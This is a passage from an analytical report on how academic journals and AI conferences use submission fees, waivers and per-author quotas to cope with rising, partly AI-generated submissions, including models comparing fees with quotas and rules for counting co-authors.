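*California Management Review* introduced a submission fee on 1 September 2026 because submissions were rising. ConJunction's *Submission Fees Are Coming* (2026) puts the fee at $75 to $150 per article, payable even if the editor desk-rejects it. Lawford reports that the journal had already tried limiting submissions and found that insufficient. The fee is only three months old, so it is too early to judge its effect.

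In 2026, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 for each submission that shared an author with another submission (*Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025). As the conference words the rule, both papers incurred the fee, so going from one paper to two cost $200, and a third cost another $100. A student with a single paper could also face the charge if a supervisor who co-authored it had submitted another.

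IJCAI reserves all the proceeds for its reviewers, so it can't add them to its surplus. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* sets out three levels of reward. Reviewers who did everything on time and took on extra papers get free registration, and others get 50 or 25 percent off. These discounts only benefit reviewers who attend the conference. Unused money goes towards the next year's rewards.

Submission fees would raise modest sums. If authors paid $100 each for half of the 6,000 papers submitted to a conference, the fees would raise $300,000. With three reviews per paper and six per reviewer, which is roughly what IJCAI's *Call for PC Members* asks for, the conference would need 3,000 reviewers and could pay each of them $100. NeurIPS earned about $418 in registration fees per attendee in 2024, so the money could not cover free entry for every reviewer.

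IJCAI received 6,342 full submissions and accepted 858 of them, including demonstrations and other associated tracks, according to the German AI research centre DFKI (2026). *Conference Information*, on the listing site MyHuiban, gives 5,404 submissions for 2025, which implies growth of 17 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS grew by 42 percent in the same year.

The slower growth at IJCAI is weak evidence that the fee deterred some authors. The two IJCAI counts may cover different tracks, and the conferences attract different authors. The 2026 meeting was also held jointly with the European conference ECAI, which may have brought in more papers and hidden part of the fee's effect. A better test would compare how many papers each author submitted before and after the charge.

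### Money and merit

The main objection to submission fees is that they select authors by wealth. Leonhard Dobusch, the organisation scholar who wrote the *ConJunction* post, argues that the fees barely affect researchers at well-funded universities but shut out others. Researchers who can pay publish more, which helps them win more funding.

In the model, a fee favours the authors who value an attempt most, who may not have the best papers. With the numbers from the six-month example, an author whose university pays the $143 will submit a paper if it has at least a 12 percent chance of acceptance. An author who pays personally needs at least 16 percent. A much poorer author, for whom $143 is as hard to find as $715 would be for the others, needs at least 31 percent. The fee would therefore keep out some of the poorer author's good papers while letting in worse ones from the author whose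 university pays.

Some journals already charge substantial submission fees. *Financial Management* charges members $250 and professional non-members $350, which includes a year's membership. Submitting a paper to five journals at the member rate would cost $1,250. *The Marginalizing Effect of Journal Submission Fees in Accounting and Finance* (Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan, 2023) found, according to Fourie, that fees narrow the choice of journals open to authors with fewer resources.

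If AI gives every author more manuscripts to send, a journal has to keep raising its fee to hold submissions steady. Lawford shows that if a paper's value has a ceiling, the fee can eventually exclude the most price-sensitive authors altogether, whereas a limit on papers per author leaves everyone some chances.

Waivers are the usual remedy for authors who can't afford a submission fee. Fourie found 88 journals with a waiver for authors in low-income countries and 18 with a student rate. Country-based waivers are easy to administer, but they exclude an unemployed researcher in Paris and may help a well-funded one in a poor country.

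Fee waivers can also cost a journal more than the lost fees, because they can attract extra papers that need reviewing. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, charges $143 for each, and uses the fees to pay reviewers $114 per report. It then waives the fee for authors in poor countries, and their submissions rise from 100 to 200. The journal now collects $128,700 instead of $143,000 and needs 1,375 reports instead of 1,250, so it can pay only $94 per report. Whether the waiver improves what the journal publishes depends on how good the 100 extra papers are, and Fourie's census has no information on the quality of papers like these.

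*Management Science* waives its submission fee for anyone who reports financial hardship, without asking for an explanation. This largely answers the objection that fees exclude authors who can't afford them, but someone submitting dozens of AI-generated papers can claim the same waiver. INFORMS members also pay no fee for each paper beyond their annual dues. The fee can still raise money for data checks, but it probably does little to limit submissions.

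IJCAI charges only for additional papers, so authors with one paper to submit pay nothing, while those who submit more pay a fee. A rich laboratory can afford that fee, however. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that any monetary fee will be either too low to deter people or too high for researchers without institutional support. It proposes that conferences charge authors in credits, which they would earn by reviewing and could not freely transfer.

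Authors would earn submission credits by reviewing, which is the work venues are short of. A researcher with little money could earn as many credits as a rich one, but reviewing takes time, which a lecturer with a heavy teaching load may lack. Conferences would also have to grade reviews before awarding credits, as *Biology Open* does before paying for them.

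## Limiting how many papers an author may submit

A submission quota limits how many papers an author may send to a venue in a given period. It doesn't require anyone to detect AI use, so it avoids false accusations, and it gives rich and poor authors the same number of slots. An author with ten manuscripts and two slots has to hold back eight, presumably the weakest, so the venue benefits from the author's judgement before an editor reads anything.

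### Lawford's model

Lawford works out how much this choice could improve what a venue receives. In the model, an author has *M* manuscripts and may submit *K* of them. Each manuscript has a value between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. If the author submits the best *K*, their expected average value is:

*1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))*

With two slots, this gives:

| Manuscripts the author has | Average value if the author submits all of them | Average value if the author submits the best two |
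|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Without a quota, an author who goes from writing 10 manuscripts to 20 doubles the reviewers' work. With a quota of two, the reviewers still read two manuscripts, and those are better on average because the author picks them from 20 instead of 10. Lawford does not claim that AI improves research. If the extra manuscripts are all poor, the author submits the same two as before.

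The gain is probably smaller at a journal, because authors finish papers one at a time and must decide whether to use a slot before they know what they will write next. A quota also excludes some good manuscripts. The third-best of ten is worth 0.73 on average, but its author can't submit it, even though the quota lets someone else submit a single manuscript worth 0.50.

### When a quota beats a fee

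A submission fee avoids this waste because authors can pay to submit however many strong manuscripts they have, whether that is four or none. Lawford compares a quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. If each author has ten manuscripts and the venue can handle two per author, the fee has to deter authors from submitting anything worth less than 0.80. If everyone responds the same way to the fee, the submitted papers average 0.90, compared with 0.86 under the quota.

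But authors differ in how easily they can pay. Suppose universities pay part of the fee for half of them, who then submit every paper worth more than 0.65, while the other half submit only papers worth more than 0.95. The first group submits 3.5 papers each and the second group half a paper each, so the venue still receives an average of two per author. The average value is 0.84, slightly below the quota's, because reviewers spend most of their time on the first group's papers, which are weaker on average.

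The quota therefore does better than the fee when authors' cut-offs differ enough. With ten manuscripts and two slots, the standard deviation of the cut-offs has to be at least 0.12, compared with 0.15 in the example. In the simplest version of the model, this requires authors' sensitivity to the fee to vary by about 15 percent of its average. Real differences in what authors can afford are probably larger. The fee does even worse if it most deters the authors with the best work, and better if it mainly deters authors with weak work.

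AI makes these differences matter more, because the fee has to rise as authors produce more manuscripts. If half of the authors feel the fee 1.5 times as strongly as the rest, it shuts them out completely once everyone has 12 manuscripts. The average quality of submitted papers is then 0.83 under the fee and 0.88 under the quota. However, Lawford compares only the quality of the papers reviewers read and does not count the money the fee raises, which a venue could spend on reviewing.

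### Can authors rank their own papers?

The model assumes that authors know which of their papers are better. The conference survey mentioned earlier found that authors are poor at predicting acceptance, but under a quota they only need to rank their own papers correctly. An overconfident author who gives three papers chances of 90, 70 and 50 percent will choose the same one as a realistic author who gives them 40, 25 and 10 percent.

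There is some evidence that authors can rank their own papers accurately. Lawford cites a study by Su and co-authors, who found that ICML authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because papers on fashionable topics also attract them and authors may do more to promote the papers they like best.

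Those authors presumably knew their papers well. Someone who has a language model write ten papers and reads none of them can only choose two at random, so the submitted papers will be worth 0.50 on average. The quota still spares reviewers the other eight, but it doesn't make the submitted papers better on average.

Authors may also choose papers for reasons other than quality, such as which one a student needs to graduate. Shah (2026) points out in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* that co-authors don't always agree on which of their joint papers is best.

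Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a strict quota at a large machine-learning conference, under which each lead author submits only their two favourite papers. They assumed that authors judge their own papers considerably more reliably than a single reviewer. The quota reduced reviewing hours by 24 percent, and the papers that authors held back were weaker on average than those they submitted. However, authors also held back about 6 percent of the best papers (those in the top 3 percent). The conference accepted 89 percent of the best papers, compared with 91 percent without a quota.

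These results are compatible with Lawford's. A quota can greatly improve the average submission while barely changing what the conference accepts. Reviewers would have rejected most of the weaker papers anyway, so the quota mainly saves them time.

### The new limits

Several venues introduced limits in 2026. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* published its rules in a policy document (JPART (2026)), and Lawford describes those of *The Accounting Review* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

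| Venue | Limit for each author | Start |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two new submissions a month, with no more than three in progress at once | October 2026 |
| JPART | Three submissions a year, or two if the editors desk-reject both | July 2026 |
| TMLR | A yearly budget, from which a paper takes less if it has more authors | July 2026 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | By October 2026 |
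| ICLR | 20 papers, of which only one may lack an author qualified to review | 2027 meeting |

arXiv's limits on papers in progress date from 2024. JPART allows one extra submission and one extra desk rejection until the end of 2026. Other computer science conferences have high limits like ICLR's. Shah reports that CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25 papers per author and VLDB, a database conference, allows 12 a year.

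Monthly submissions to arXiv almost doubled in the two years to September 2026, reaching 40,363. The previous doubling, from 9,869 in September 2016, took eight years. Moderators used to limit unusually prolific submitters case by case. Boboris says that this was workable when people could write only so many papers, but that AI has made it unclear what number is reasonable.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. Other authors can wait days or weeks as a result. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), so authors can't keep submitting papers until one is accepted.

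Total submissions have not yet fallen since the limit took effect. Times Higher Education reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 percent more than in September. That is above the average monthly growth of about 3 percent over the previous two years, but a single month can't show how many papers would have been submitted without the limit.

Total submissions may keep rising even if the limit stops the people Dietterich describes. If 1,000 people submit one paper a month and ten people submit 20 each, the total is 1,200. A limit of two per person reduces that to 1,020. If the 1,000 people then start using AI and submit two papers each, the total rises to 2,020 without anyone exceeding the limit. arXiv could show the limit's effect by publishing how many people submit one paper a month, how many submit two, and how many tried to submit more.

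ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author affects almost nobody. ICLR says that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than that last year, and that none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit high because students in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor expects to co-author.

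If authors are still over a limit at the final deadline, ICLR rejects their excess papers at random. An author who wants to protect their best papers therefore has to withdraw others before the deadline.

The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer affects more people. By the figures given earlier, about 8 percent of submissions to the 2026 meeting lacked a qualified reviewer and came from authors with more than one such paper. If these authors had two each, the rule would have removed half of their papers, or about 4 percent of all submissions. A simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues gives 3.6 percent. Even with both limits, ICLR received 40,500 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as for 2026, so a reduction of this size was small compared with the growth.

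JPART received 45 to 50 submissions a month when its current editors took over in autumn 2023, and 119 in April 2026. Its limit on desk rejections targets authors who repeatedly submit weak papers. *Organization Science* desk-rejected about 70 percent of its most AI-written submissions and 44 percent of its least AI-written ones. If JPART's editors rejected papers at those rates and each decision were independent, authors in the first group would lose their third slot about half the time and authors in the second group about a fifth of the time. The journal has not reported any results and will review the policy in June 2027.

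### Counting co-authors

Most papers have several authors, so a venue has to decide whose limit each paper counts towards. arXiv counts a paper only towards the limit of the person who submits it. An astronomy blogger, telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. Ten colleagues who write every paper together could submit 20 papers a month.

JPART closes this loophole by counting each paper in full against every listed author. But this treats a researcher who wrote two papers alone the same as one who contributed a little to two papers by large teams, although the first is responsible for much more of the reviewers' work.

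A venue could instead divide each paper equally among its authors, so that a paper with five authors counts as a fifth of a paper toward each author's limit. Authors could then submit more papers by adding names. Someone with a limit of two could submit two papers alone, or ten papers with four invented or borrowed co-authors on each.

Shah proposes a compromise, the harmonic rule, in which the cost to each author falls more slowly as the number of authors rises. The venue chooses how many papers a person may submit alone and a maximum that nobody can exceed, however many co-authors they have. If it chooses 2 and 20, each author starts with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them:

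*0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a)*

For five authors, the sum in brackets is 2.28, so the paper costs each of them 0.49 and they can submit four such papers. The three ways of counting allow:

| Authors on each paper | Counted in full | Divided equally | Harmonic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 papers | 2 papers | 2 papers |
| 5 | 2 papers | 10 papers | 4 papers |
| 20 | 2 papers | 40 papers | 5 papers |

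Shah bases the rule on a model of how people share out credit for a paper, which surveys in several fields support. In that model, the lead author of a five-author paper gets 44 percent of the credit. With equal division, a lead author who adds four names to every paper gets credit worth 4.4 solo papers instead of 2. Under the harmonic rule, the same person gets credit worth less than 2 solo papers, so adding names doesn't increase the author's credit.

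This protection depends on employers giving less credit for papers with more authors. The harmonic rule is weakest where a university pays every author a full bonus or counts each paper in full for promotion, because four papers with borrowed names are then worth twice as much as two without them.

The submission budget discourages authors from adding each other's names to their papers. Two people who each submit one solo paper use 2 units in total. If they add each other as co-authors, each paper uses 0.7 units of each person's budget, for a total of 2.8. TMLR adopted a more general version of the rule after its submissions tripled in a year and many people sent in four to six papers within a week or two.

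### Borrowed names

Authors can still add a co-author who hasn't used all their own submissions. ICLR's rule for papers without a qualified reviewer makes qualified people especially valuable as co-authors, because adding one frees a paper from the limit. That person could be added to as many as 20 papers. The organisers acknowledge that the rule gives qualified researchers a reason to offer authorship on work they didn't do, and say they are watching for it. Paper mills already sell places on author lists, so they might start paying qualified researchers for the use of their names.

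ICLR chose the 20-paper limit partly to keep authors from lending their names on a very large scale. A lower limit would make each borrowed name less useful but would also affect a larger number of honest supervisors. Requiring the qualified author to review helps a little because lending a name then takes some work, although a dishonest lender could have a language model write the reviews.

### Students, large groups and newcomers

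When a paper counts in full against every author, a supervisor's other papers can stop a student from submitting. Suppose a professor has submitted three papers to JPART with three different students. A fourth student, who has submitted nothing, can't submit a paper with the professor there until January. The student has to wait, send it elsewhere or leave the professor's name off, which would be dishonest if the professor did a substantial part of the work. The harmonic rule makes this less common but doesn't prevent it.

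An author with many good papers is in a similar position. Shah suggests returning some of an author's budget when a paper is accepted, or giving a larger budget to people who review. Either would help productive researchers without helping people who mass-produce weak papers. Lawford notes that letting authors trade slots would also help those with the most good work, but the slots would then go to whoever could afford them, as they do under a fee.

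ICLR's rule mainly restricts newcomers. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, people who had just entered the field made up 29 percent of authors but led 76 percent of the papers the rule blocked. Those papers were about as good as the others, because conference decisions are so noisy that a past acceptance is weak evidence of an author's ability.

ICLR's own figures suggest that the blocked papers are weaker than those in the simulation, since submissions without a qualified reviewer did much worse than others at the 2026 meeting. The simulation leaves out low-effort papers, which may explain the difference, so the real rule probably blocks more weak papers than the simulated one. It still blocks some good papers, and the organisers mention those by researchers from other fields whose publications don't qualify them, and by junior researchers with several strong papers that careless reviewers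 rejected in earlier rounds.

### Where the other papers go

A limit at one venue doesn't stop anyone from submitting elsewhere. An author with ten manuscripts can send three to JPART and the other seven to rival journals, which may ask the same people to review them. The limit saves JPART's editors time, but it may not reduce the work of reviewers shared between journals. A limit across all journals would avoid this, but publishers would have to share records of who submitted what, including the papers they rejected.

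Authors may also respond to a limit by combining several thin papers into one substantial one. The limit would then reverse the usual incentive to split work into many small papers, and readers would probably benefit. Reviewing time would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of papers, because a larger paper takes longer to check.

A limit can save or lose money for a journal funded by article processing charges (APCs), depending on which papers authors hold back. At the prices used earlier, the journal saves $43 for each paper held back that had a 3 percent chance of acceptance, and loses $280 for each one that had a 20 percent chance. So the journal can afford a limit that stops only mass submission, but it has a financial reason not to set one low enough to affect productive authors with good papers.

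### Screening instead of limits

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that venues should change how they judge papers instead of limiting who may submit them, because under a limit each remaining paper still gets three unreliable reviews. Their staged funnel ranks short summaries first, then gives the best papers full reviews. It would choose better papers and save about 43 percent of reviewing hours, compared with 24 percent for the strict two-paper quota.

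That comparison depends on how many papers each author has. A two-paper limit saves 24 percent in the simulation because most authors don't have many more than two. If every author used AI to produce ten, the same limit would save 80 percent, while the funnel would still require reading part of every paper. Limits are also much easier to introduce. arXiv's limit took effect the day it was announced, whereas a conference would have to test the funnel's rankings and AI check before relying on them for decisions that affect authors' careers.

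Venues can also allow unlimited submissions but require more work from authors in return. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions to the shared review system for language-processing conferences, 62 percent more than in the January round, while the number of reviewers grew by only 23 percent. ARR responded by giving submitting authors more reviewing to do. This lets an author with ten good papers submit them all, but someone has to check the quality of the extra reviews.
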